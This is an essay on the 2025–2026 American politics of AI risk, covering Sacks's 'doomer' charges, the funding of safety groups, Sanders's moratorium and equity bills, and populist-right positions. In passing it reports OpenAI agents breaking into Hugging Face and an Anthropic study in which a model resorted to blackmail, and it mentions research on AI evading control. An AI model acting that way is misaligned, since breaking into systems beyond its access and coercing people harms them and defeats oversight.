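Sacks also said he was raising the subject because many Republicans did not realise where the ideology came from or who was funding it. He told them that the donors were "Trump haters" and that Moskovitz was a "hardcore leftist" who had supported San Francisco's progressive district attorney. This is an almost pure party cue, because it gives Republicans a reason to reject a warning about AI without considering whether it is correct.

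Yet on the same programme Sacks acknowledged "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and said he thought about it all the time. His co-hosts agreed, though Jason Calacanis likened the scenario to science fiction and Chamath Palihapitiya considered current models too close to autocomplete to be worth fearing yet. Sacks put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30 per cent and the existential risk much lower. He argued that rules meant to eliminate the smaller risk would increase the larger one, because China would not follow them.

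This is a serious argument, but it compares only probabilities. Permanently losing control of the technology would be worse than falling behind China, so even a 5 per cent chance of losing control could matter more than a 30 per cent chance of falling behind. The two risks may also be connected, because an accident becomes more likely if American companies skip safety tests to stay ahead of China.

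Palihapitiya suggested a simpler motive, fundraising, and said that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with it. His only support was that a chatbot would find his claim "relatively accurate". Critics on the left have made the same connection. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, 17 days before Anthropic raised $30 billion. But Anthropic raises money often and Amodei warns often, so some of his warnings will fall close to a funding round by chance. Establishing a pattern would require showing that he warns more in the weeks before a round than at other times.

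### August 2025: "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

In August Sacks turned from the motives of people who warn about AI to their predictions. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarises a long post on X in which he declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks wrote that doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave every rival behind. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He added that open-source models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, which made a monopoly less likely, and that start-ups still had plenty of work adapting general models to particular jobs.

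Sacks also thought people remained firmly in charge, because they had to give a model its context, write the prompts, check the output and repeat the process until the output was useful. He wrote that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He thought predictions of mass unemployment were as overhyped as AGI.

Some people had predicted a sudden takeoff by a single system, and a close contest between several companies is evidence against that prediction. It is much weaker evidence against the view that the danger will come later, or from several systems at once. Competition could even increase that danger, since a company that stops to test a model may fall behind one that doesn't. Open-source models do spread power more widely, but nobody can recall one after its release if it turns out to be dangerous.

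Sacks's point about human control would hold only for a short time, as he partly acknowledged by writing that conditions were good "right now". He was describing the models of August 2025, but most people who fear a loss of control were worried about later, more capable models. On jobs, Lichtenberg cites a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that layoffs had jumped in July and that nearly half were connected to AI and "technological updates". That is weak evidence too, because blaming AI for layoffs may make an employer look better than admitting to falling sales.

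### October 2025: the accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears about the technology he was helping to build. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", which people would have to understand before they could tame it. On 14 October Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

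The theory of regulatory capture is strongest if we assume everyone is sincere. If Anthropic's leaders really think advanced AI is dangerous, they will already have hired safety researchers and written policies for testing their models. A law requiring such policies would then cost them almost nothing extra, while a newer competitor would have to start from scratch. If dozens of states pass different laws, only the largest companies can comfortably keep up with them all.

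Legislators who don't understand the technology will also ask the leading companies for advice, and those companies will recommend the precautions they already take. The resulting rules could hold back challengers and do little for safety, without anyone intending it. A company's request for regulation doesn't prove that the regulation is good, even if the company's fears are honest.

SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, partly fits this description. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, which Anthropic was already doing. Amodei (2025) answered Sacks for the company a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that start-ups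 are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The exemption protects the companies Sacks said he was worried about, though a legislature could lower the threshold later.

Amodei used much of the statement to argue that Anthropic was not the administration's enemy. It had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and had hired both Republicans and Democrats. It had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed 99 to 1. He wanted one federal standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, and supported California's law only because Congress was too slow. On keeping advanced chips out of China, he sided with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. Their position complicates Sacks's earlier claim on All-In that the people behind Biden's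 chip limits were "trying to rebrand themselves as China Hawks".

The behaviour of Anthropic's competitors is a better reason to doubt the theory than anything in the statement. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, and Meta and OpenAI have since backed political groups that campaign against "doomers". At most, one large company is trying to capture the regulators against the wishes of several others. That is possible, but very different from the plan Sacks described on All-In, in which the government would pick two or three winners in exchange for "woke" models.

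Many of the people who warn about AI, including Hinton and Bengio, also have no company to protect. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes two others who left the industry. Jeffrey Ladish quit Anthropic in 2022 and set up a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, sees "a real risk" that many people in AI safety are too cozy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Ladish depends on donors who share his fears, so he still has some incentives, but a wish to shield Anthropic from start-ups poorly explains what either man says.

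Some critics of the industry suspect the companies of the opposite scheme, in which talk of catastrophe keeps regulation away. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European civil-society group, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered damaging evidence by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, flood the public with potential future risks instead. Sacks claims that the same warnings bring regulation on, so he and Kayser-Bril can hardly both be right about their effect.

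### November 2025 to January 2026: the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By November Sacks was applying the charge to public opinion as a whole. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports a post in which he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm.

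He used the same figures in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" and thought the country might lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws. One sign of this pessimism was Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres. But Bove notes that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had asked for limits on them in the same month. Sacks left the White House that March but kept making the argument, and in June he extended it to climate change.

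The charge makes two claims, that the money exists and that it caused the public's distrust, and it encourages people to conclude that the warnings are false. Each of these three points needs its own evidence, and Sacks has good evidence only that the money exists.

### Where the billion dollars comes from

Weiss-Blatt explained her arithmetic in a post on X, preserved in a collection of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*. Two summaries of publicly available data had put the funding at $500 million and $883 million. Neither included the Future of Life Institute's roughly $665 million. She added that sum to each, got totals of roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and summarized them as "over $1 billion".

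Figures from other sources suggest this is about the right size. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Tallinn's main vehicle, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave away about $34 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* calculates that 86 per cent of it funded work on AI.

The total includes more than money for propaganda. Weiss-Blatt's map covers university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups, and much of Open Philanthropy's money pays for technical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended. More than half of her lower total is cryptocurrency that Buterin gave to the Future of Life Institute, a gift that EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* dates to 2021. She added this gift, which the institute could spend over many years, to other donors'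 grants. A count of the money spent on frightening the public would leave out the research and be much smaller.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, did not dispute the amount in its reply to Roytburg. A spokesperson said that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that AI could speed up science and economic growth, but that it also posed some unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The foundation described the work it supports as nonpartisan. That may be true, but it would not reassure a Republican who objects to Moskovitz's donations to Democrats.

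Technology companies also pay to influence opinion about AI. UnHerd, which is scathing about effective altruism and accepts Weiss-Blatt's estimate, reports that companies including Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have paid influencers as much as $600,000 to promote their products.

### Whether the money caused the distrust

For most of the past decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and built up a supply of experts for AI companies, universities and government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *lukeprog's Quick takes*, by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, attributes most of the concrete progress to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and little of it to "splashy public communications".

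Weiss-Blatt's own research supports the same conclusion. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* collects old forum posts in which leading effective altruists advised one another to talk publicly about malaria nets and keep fairly quiet about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered mainly because it drew people towards "the actual plot". Weiss-Blatt makes a good case that newcomers were misled about the movement's priorities, but people who hid their fear of AI to avoid looking strange were not then running a campaign to spread it. She also reports that AI safety groups have since tested which extinction messages work best on voters of each party, age and level of education, which is much closer to what Sacks describes.

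AI safety groups have only recently tried to reach a mass audience. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a programme to fund online content about AI safety. It planned to spend $100,000 a month and has supported 30 projects. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got only about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one video that it paid an established creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million.

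In 2026 the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. In return, 60 per cent of their posts during that time had to be about AI's impact on society. Posts about workplace automation counted as well as posts about catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs. Others had previously made videos about climate change or romance novels. The condition did not dictate their opinions, but at the closing event in Berkeley they got advice on how to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

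Some of the resulting material is sensational. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, said a video had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in its title to "murder", using a detail buried in an Anthropic research paper. It then drew 10 million views. Hank Green, a popular science broadcaster, made a sponsored episode with ControlAI but still leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

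A paid campaign does exist and reaches millions of people, but it came too late to explain the survey Sacks cites, which Stanford University published in 2025 using answers from 2024. The gap between China and the United States could also have many other causes, such as censorship in China or its faster economic growth. Sacks himself said in Davos that optimism about AI was lower across Western countries. He would have a stronger case if people who had seen the funded material had become more hostile to AI than similar people who hadn't.

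People's reasons for distrusting AI do not fit his theory well either. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The foundation had good reason to hope for a different answer. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and unemployment, and that these are not the fears the billionaires talk about. The donors could still have contributed to the distrust, since some of the creators they support cover jobs. But an office worker can become uneasy just from watching a chatbot do part of her work.

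### Whether the warnings are true

A donor's money is not evidence for or against what the donor believes. As Adelstein told Roytburg, some wealthy people's agreement about a serious risk "isn't an argument against it". A more relevant objection addresses the claim itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. They think such forecasts overestimate existing systems and underestimate how complicated the real world is. This objection leaves open what later systems might do, but Sacks, who accepted that the risk was above zero, could have based his case on it.

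Funding matters more when an outsider has to decide whose assessment to trust. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a populist attack on the network published in June 2026, predicts that tens of billions of dollars will flow to groups that oppose the administration. TNW, a technology news site, observes that the money comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets.

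Some effective altruists share this worry. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, warns that organisations meant to help oversee companies like Anthropic will apparently soon depend on donations from Anthropic's people. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to call Anthropic's models dangerous or its warnings exaggerated.

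## Early 2026: left and right are each divided over AI

Sacks had described fear of AI as manufactured by left-wing donors, but in February 2026 people on the left were arguing over whether the left had refused to take AI seriously at all. *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay by Dan Kagan-Kans in Transformer, accused left-wing intellectuals of treating the technology as a fraud and leaving the right to think about its future.

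His main evidence came from magazines. A writer in The Nation compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. The New Republic said that chatbots "simply 'predict'" the next word and cannot think. The New York Review of Books described them as plagiarists that rearrange old text, and N+1 credited them with "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no intelligence. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

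Kagan-Kans traced this view to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who, with Timnit Gebru and two others, wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, even in principle, because it never connects them to the things they stand for. Better models could not refute this, because it is a claim about what meaning is. Many people who repeat it take it as a claim about what AI can do, but a system might not understand the word "invoice" in Bender's sense and still process invoices well enough to replace a clerk.

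Kagan-Kans also thought the phrase "it only predicts the next word" made a hard task sound easy, since predicting text on every subject may force a system to build some internal picture of the world. He compared the left's use of the phrase to climate sceptics' old argument that carbon dioxide can hardly matter because it makes up just 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. Four months later, Sacks likened people worried about AI to climate alarmists.

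Kagan-Kans was less convincing about jobs. Doctorow and Bender both say that bosses are replacing workers with AI that cannot do the work, a picture he called "practically Cubist". But employers often accept a worse substitute if it is cheap enough, as with automated phone menus, so it is consistent to think little of chatbots and still expect them to replace workers.

Kagan-Kans was also writing mostly about intellectuals. He thought left-of-centre politicians were doing better because their constituents kept raising the subject, and gave Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, as examples. Still, he judged the right more alert overall. Its accelerationists and Bannon's followers agree on little, but neither group thinks the technology is fake.

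### "Winning the debate"

The best-known reply was *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026) by Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labour. He pointed out that Americans routinely told pollsters they were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, and that local coalitions were blocking data centres. Hollywood's actors and writers had won wide sympathy in 2023 when they went on strike partly to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant credited much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, energy supplies and artists whose work companies use without permission. He suspected that people who call the left ignorant about AI want to change the terms of the debate.

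The polls show that the public shares some of the left's worries, but they don't show that it learned them from the left. Sacks had the same problem when he attributed the public's distrust to effective altruists' money. Merchant partly allowed for this by giving some credit to AI executives, who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's job. He also introduced Transformer as an "effective altruist" newsletter, a label that marks its side for left-wing readers much as "doomer" does for readers on the right.

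Merchant and Kagan-Kans were mostly answering different questions. Merchant was right that the left had plenty to say about AI in the workplace and the neighbourhood, but Kagan-Kans's complaint was that few people on the left had thought about what much more capable systems might do.

Catherine Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she wrote that whether AGI is near doesn't matter politically, because AI is already changing society. She thought her own side's work "lacks soul" and offers phrases such as "algorithmic bias" to people who are worried about their children, relationships and sense of purpose. The most compelling argument for regulation she had heard came from Steve Bannon.

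How capable AI becomes still matters for policy. In an interview that July, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment told Merchant that if companies are mainly using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology then flops, the problem would probably resolve itself fairly quickly. If the technology keeps improving, he said, unions and governments will need plans for a much larger and more permanent loss of work.

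### Existential risk as an ideology of the rich

Some critics on the left accept that AI is powerful but distrust talk of extinction. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp make the most careful version of this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they criticize longtermism, the view that an action's effects on the far future should usually outweigh its effects on people today.

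Longtermists multiply the chance of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. If 10 trillion people might live in future centuries, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point counts as saving 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. By this measure, it outweighs any present injustice. Müller and Spielkamp object that the arithmetic looks neutral but leaves out rights and dignity, which cannot be converted into numbers. They also point out that the probabilities, like any p(doom), are only opinions.

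They add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because profits are safe unless AI gets out of control, and in that case profits no longer matter. Biased hiring software, by contrast, can lead to lawsuits now.

Their case against longtermism is strong, but a person can fear extinction without being a longtermist. Even without counting future generations, a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who wants to dismiss that risk has to argue that 5 per cent is far too high, not just that it is an opinion. The risk is also not always convenient for companies, because a serious attempt to prevent it could stop them from releasing their products.

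Müller and Spielkamp also accuse believers in superintelligence of treating its arrival as inevitable. That accusation fits Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban superintelligence.

Nathalie Maréchal was much angrier in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, published by Tech Policy Press in September 2026. She describes belief in AGI as the creed of billionaires who expect to merge with machines and want a world in which other people are superfluous. Elon Musk is her main example. She draws on Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Maréchal thinks officials avoid discussing these beliefs because they sound too bizarre, but have accepted the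 believers' conclusion that AI will transform everything and people can only adapt.

The TESCREAL acronym groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to prevent it. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes a similar complaint about Torres, who tends to write as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs must hold the others. It is still reasonable to ask what the richest people in the world believe, especially when they are spending trillions of dollars on it. Sacks and Maréchal both trace ideas about AI to a rich and ideological network, but Sacks told Republicans that its donors were leftists, while Maréchal calls its worldview "technofascism".

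### Socialists who take the risk seriously

Other socialists treat the profit motive as a reason to expect a catastrophe. In a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin two years earlier, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that an obedient AGI would be a capitalist's ideal worker, since it would need no wages or bathroom breaks and would never join a union. Companies were therefore racing to build such systems, even though some of their own leaders thought the technology could wipe out humanity. Lovely also argued that corporations are already good at continuing to do dangerous things that the public wants them to stop, and that they would become harder to restrain as AI made them richer.

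His left-wing friends told him that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, which did not reassure him. He thought the bitter quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hid a more important division, between those who want AI to be profitable and those who want it to be humane.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, has come to a similar position. At the start of 2025 he had barely mentioned AI. That December he was probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national halt to data centre construction. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he cited jobs and children's development. By March 2026, when he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill, he was also citing the risk of human extinction.

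### The data centre moratorium

Sanders begins the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* with a list of ten prominent people and what they have said or done. Six entries are mainly about machines replacing workers, including one about Amazon's reported plan to automate at least 600,000 warehouse jobs. The list also includes Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, for predicting that constant surveillance will keep citizens "on their best behavior", and Mark Zuckerberg for a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction is ninth. A second list quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause, including Musk, Altman and Amodei.

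The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. Those laws would have to require the federal government to check, before approving AI products for release, that the products do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, would get no subsidies, and would have to create union jobs, and nearby residents could refuse them.

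Only the first of these conditions has much to do with losing control of AI. Someone who cares only about extinction might well support a halt to data centres, but this halt would continue after the safety problem was solved if Congress was still debating union wages. Trump later wrote that the people who fear AI, oppose data centres and worry about the climate are the same people. This was a fairly accurate description of Sanders's bill, which combines those concerns, but not of most people who hold any one of them.

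Sanders would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. That would make it harder for American companies to build their data centres abroad instead, but it would not stop China from using its own chips.

In the announcement from Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez focused instead on sexual deepfakes of women and children, rising electricity bills, and immigration agents using AI for surveillance. She also referred to the "existential harm AI poses to our society", though she probably did not mean extinction. When she introduced the House version in June, her office's press release closely followed the Senate one but replaced Sanders's warning about "the future of humanity" with a reference to "long-term economic and social stability".

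Nine of the more than 200 House Democrats cosponsored Ocasio-Cortez's bill. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Other Democrats were courting the industry. Michigan Democrats quarrelled after Governor Gretchen Whitmer appeared with Altman at the site of a large data centre.

### Half of every large AI company

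Sanders's second bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, is based on a different complaint. According to its findings, AI gets its value from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, and a few "oligarchs" have essentially stolen this work without paying for it. The findings do not mention extinction. In his press release, Sanders also cited threats to jobs, privacy and mental health, and said that Americans needed the power to slow AI down.

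The bill would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each would have to create as many new shares as it already had and give them to a public fund, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5 per cent. A company with several classes of shares would have to do this for each class, which would prevent founders from keeping control through special voting stock. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to split off the AI part first.

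Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or a little over $1,000 for every American. The bill does not require the fund to sell any shares, so much of the cash for these payments would have to come from dividends. Makers of AI chips could probably afford to pay them, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites internal documents in which OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

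Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. They would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the fund's solvency, and the directors could put these goals ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. With half the shareholder votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority.

The president would appoint the commissioners from lists provided by the leaders of the House and Senate, and up to four could belong to the same party. In 2026 that would have let Trump and the Republican leadership choose them. Sanders trusts public ownership to restrain the companies, but an administration could use the same shares to push for faster development. The annual payments might also weaken the public's wish to slow AI down, since a pause could make everyone's cheque smaller. Sacks warned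 of a "corporate-government fusion".

The R Street Institute, a think tank on the free-market right, objects in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that the bill taxes companies' gross receipts and would take money they need to reinvest. In fact the bill uses gross receipts only to decide which companies must pay, and they pay in shares. It would still make raising money harder, because a company that sold new shares to investors would have to give the fund an equal number. The institute's other objection, that officials in Washington would gain too much influence over business decisions, is closer to what the bill would do.

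Some socialists wanted to go further than Sanders's proposal, and Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the case for doing so is stronger than most people realise. If technology executives are right that their products will destroy vast numbers of livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. This argument uses the executives' own warnings as a reason not to leave them in charge, which counts against the theory that such warnings are just good marketing.

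### The populist right

Bannon had been warning Trump's supporters about AI and jobs for more than a year when Sanders introduced his bills. His programme, War Room, also attacked AI companies for copyright theft and for giving enormous power to a few unelected technologists, whom Sanders calls "oligarchs".

In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the President to make the government test and approve the most powerful models before their release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, and that the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser also signed it. The signatories wrote that such models could already, or would soon, help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They wanted the government to treat AI as seriously as nuclear systems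 and aircraft.

These are fears of catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, not by machines escaping control. The demand for government approval is nearly the same as the first condition in Sanders's moratorium bill, and it goes further than SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported. White House officials mostly disagreed with the letter, and even those who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review.

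Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed legislation to address similar worries. He told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that AI threatened working people. That autumn he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a federal programme that would test for, among other things, signs of a loss of human control. He also worked with Democrats on bills to keep AI companions away from children and to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. According to Lichtenberg, the White House rebuffed Republican attempts to restrain the industry on jobs and child safety.

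Some populists talk about machines escaping control, in language that suits their audience. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes a September 2026 speech by Joe Allen, a regular on Bannon's programme. Allen called a data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" who had already "broken out and invaded other companies". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers at Anthropic or MIRI worry about the same thing, though they would describe such an incident in drier terms.

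Bracy thinks the right has an advantage here because conservatives are more used to talking about family, faith and the dignity of work. She met some of them in New Orleans at a conference on "pro-human" AI hosted by the Future of Life Institute, where people from what the organisers called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" spectrum wrote a joint declaration. Bannon had been talking to his audience about AI and jobs long before the conference, so the alliance doesn't seem to be just one more product of the donors Sacks complains about, though a sceptic could call it that because the institute hosted the meeting.

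### Bannon's and Sanders's ownership plans

In June 2026 Bannon also called for the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, writes that Bannon "went further" than Sanders, but both want a compulsory 50 per cent stake. Sanders specifies that the companies would pay in new shares, and he sets out who would vote those shares and how the public would get the money. Nolan gives no such details for Bannon's version, so it is unclear whether Bannon would want an independent commission to vote the shares, the president to control them directly, or the shares to carry no votes.

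Their reasons overlap too, since both object to the use of other people's creative work without permission and to the power of a few executives. Sanders also argues that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource, and he would spend the proceeds on things like health care and housing. Bannon's allies appeal to national strength and to the right of ordinary Americans not to be subjects of an experiment by "unelected elites".

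Trump also liked the idea of a public stake, but in a much weaker form. OpenAI had suggested that companies donate shares to a public fund, and people in the industry guessed that the donations would be 1 to 5 per cent of each company. Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but could not accept a 50 per cent stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). A small donation would cost OpenAI little and could win it political goodwill shortly before it sold shares to the public. When reporters pointed out the similarity to Sanders's proposal, Trump said that his voters' economic views and those of Sanders's voters "aren't that far apart".

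Sanders and Bannon differ more over what to do about the technology itself. Both appeared in September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Texas Public Radio reports that Sanders called there for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator, and said that the United States should "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks Americans can safely slow down if Chinese companies cannot get American technology, which is his answer to the tech right's argument that America must race because China will.

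A treaty requires some cooperation from China, which Bannon wants to cut off. In the short run, however, the two policies would look alike, because Sanders's export ban would also keep American chips out of China until China passed comparable laws.

By the summer of 2026, it was easy to find Republicans who wanted the government to license AI models and left-wing writers who thought AI was a con. Party is therefore a poor predictor of which faction in this table a person belongs to, and each faction includes people who disagree with its usual view.

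| Faction | Harm it fears most | Does it believe in existential risk? | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists and the tech right | Slower progress; defeat by China | Mostly not, though Sacks accepts a small risk | Fast development and light regulation |
| Populist right | Lost jobs, harm to children, the power of technology companies | Some do, but they seldom lead with it | Compulsory testing and approval, slower development, no American AI technology for China |
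| AI safety researchers and effective altruists | Loss of human control; AI-made weapons | Yes, with widely varying odds | Safety research and testing; for some, an international halt |
| AI ethics researchers and AlgorithmWatch | Bias, surveillance, exploited workers, unaccountable companies | Some take it seriously, others call it a distraction | Enforceable rights and accountability for existing systems |
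| Left-wing sceptics of AI's abilities | Worse jobs, stolen creative work, a financial bubble | Mostly not | Protection for workers and artists; less investment in AI |
| Sanders and his allies | Lost jobs and concentrated wealth; for Sanders, also extinction | Sanders does; others rarely mention it | A halt to data centres and public ownership; for Sanders, also a ban on superintelligence |

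## May to September 2026: the claim that AI alarm has replaced climate alarm

In early 2026 the left and the right were each divided over AI, but they had long been on opposite sides of climate change. In May a British columnist argued that alarm about AI was replacing alarm about the climate. Sacks and other American conservatives made the same argument in June, as did Trump in September.

The columnist Toby Young, an associate editor of The Spectator and a Conservative peer, wrote *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) after watching *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about the former Google executive Mo Gawdat. Gawdat tours the world warning that superintelligent machines will see people much as people see chimpanzees. The film's publicity compares it to *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film in which Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, warned about global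 warming. Young thought this comparison "rather gives the game away".

Young argues that the educated elite has an endless appetite for predictions of doom, especially ones that blame capitalists. He says climate campaigners blamed oil companies, and when demand for their warnings collapsed, new prophets appeared who blamed technology companies. In his view, the elite likes such warnings because the remedy is always more regulation, committees and academic institutes, which means more jobs for people like them. He also calls the forecasts unreliable, citing Gore's statement that the Arctic would have no summer ice by 2014.

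Young also has an objection that does not depend on the climate and bears directly on whether Gawdat is right. He thinks human-level AI is a long way off, and notes that many people in the industry expect language models never to be more than very good at particular tasks.

British magazines had made the comparison before. In December 2023, Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* complained that mocking fears of a Terminator-like AI had become as bad for one's career as questioning "existential" climate change.

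### Sacks and "the new climate change"

Sacks had left the White House by then, but NewsX's *AI will curate reality* describes him as chair of the President's council of science advisers. On 5 June he wrote on X about Sanders's plan to give the public half of every large AI company. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports that Sacks understood why even conservatives liked the plan. He blamed chief executives who had talked up AI's risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that Altman and Amodei had begun to retract their forecasts of mass unemployment, but too late to repair the public's trust.

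Sacks opposed the plan because he feared that a government could use its own AI to rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity, watch Americans on a huge scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. This is also a warning that AI could lead to disaster, though he expects the people who control the AI to cause it.

Three days later he told the television host Larry Kudlow that "AI has become the new climate change". Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him explaining that people were demanding government intervention to prevent an imminent catastrophe for which there was very little evidence. He feared that a "moral panic" would lead to an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, and that the United States would then lose its six-to-nine-month lead over China. But he said he was open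 to evidence and conceded that Anthropic's Mythos model was "at the level of a cyber weapon".

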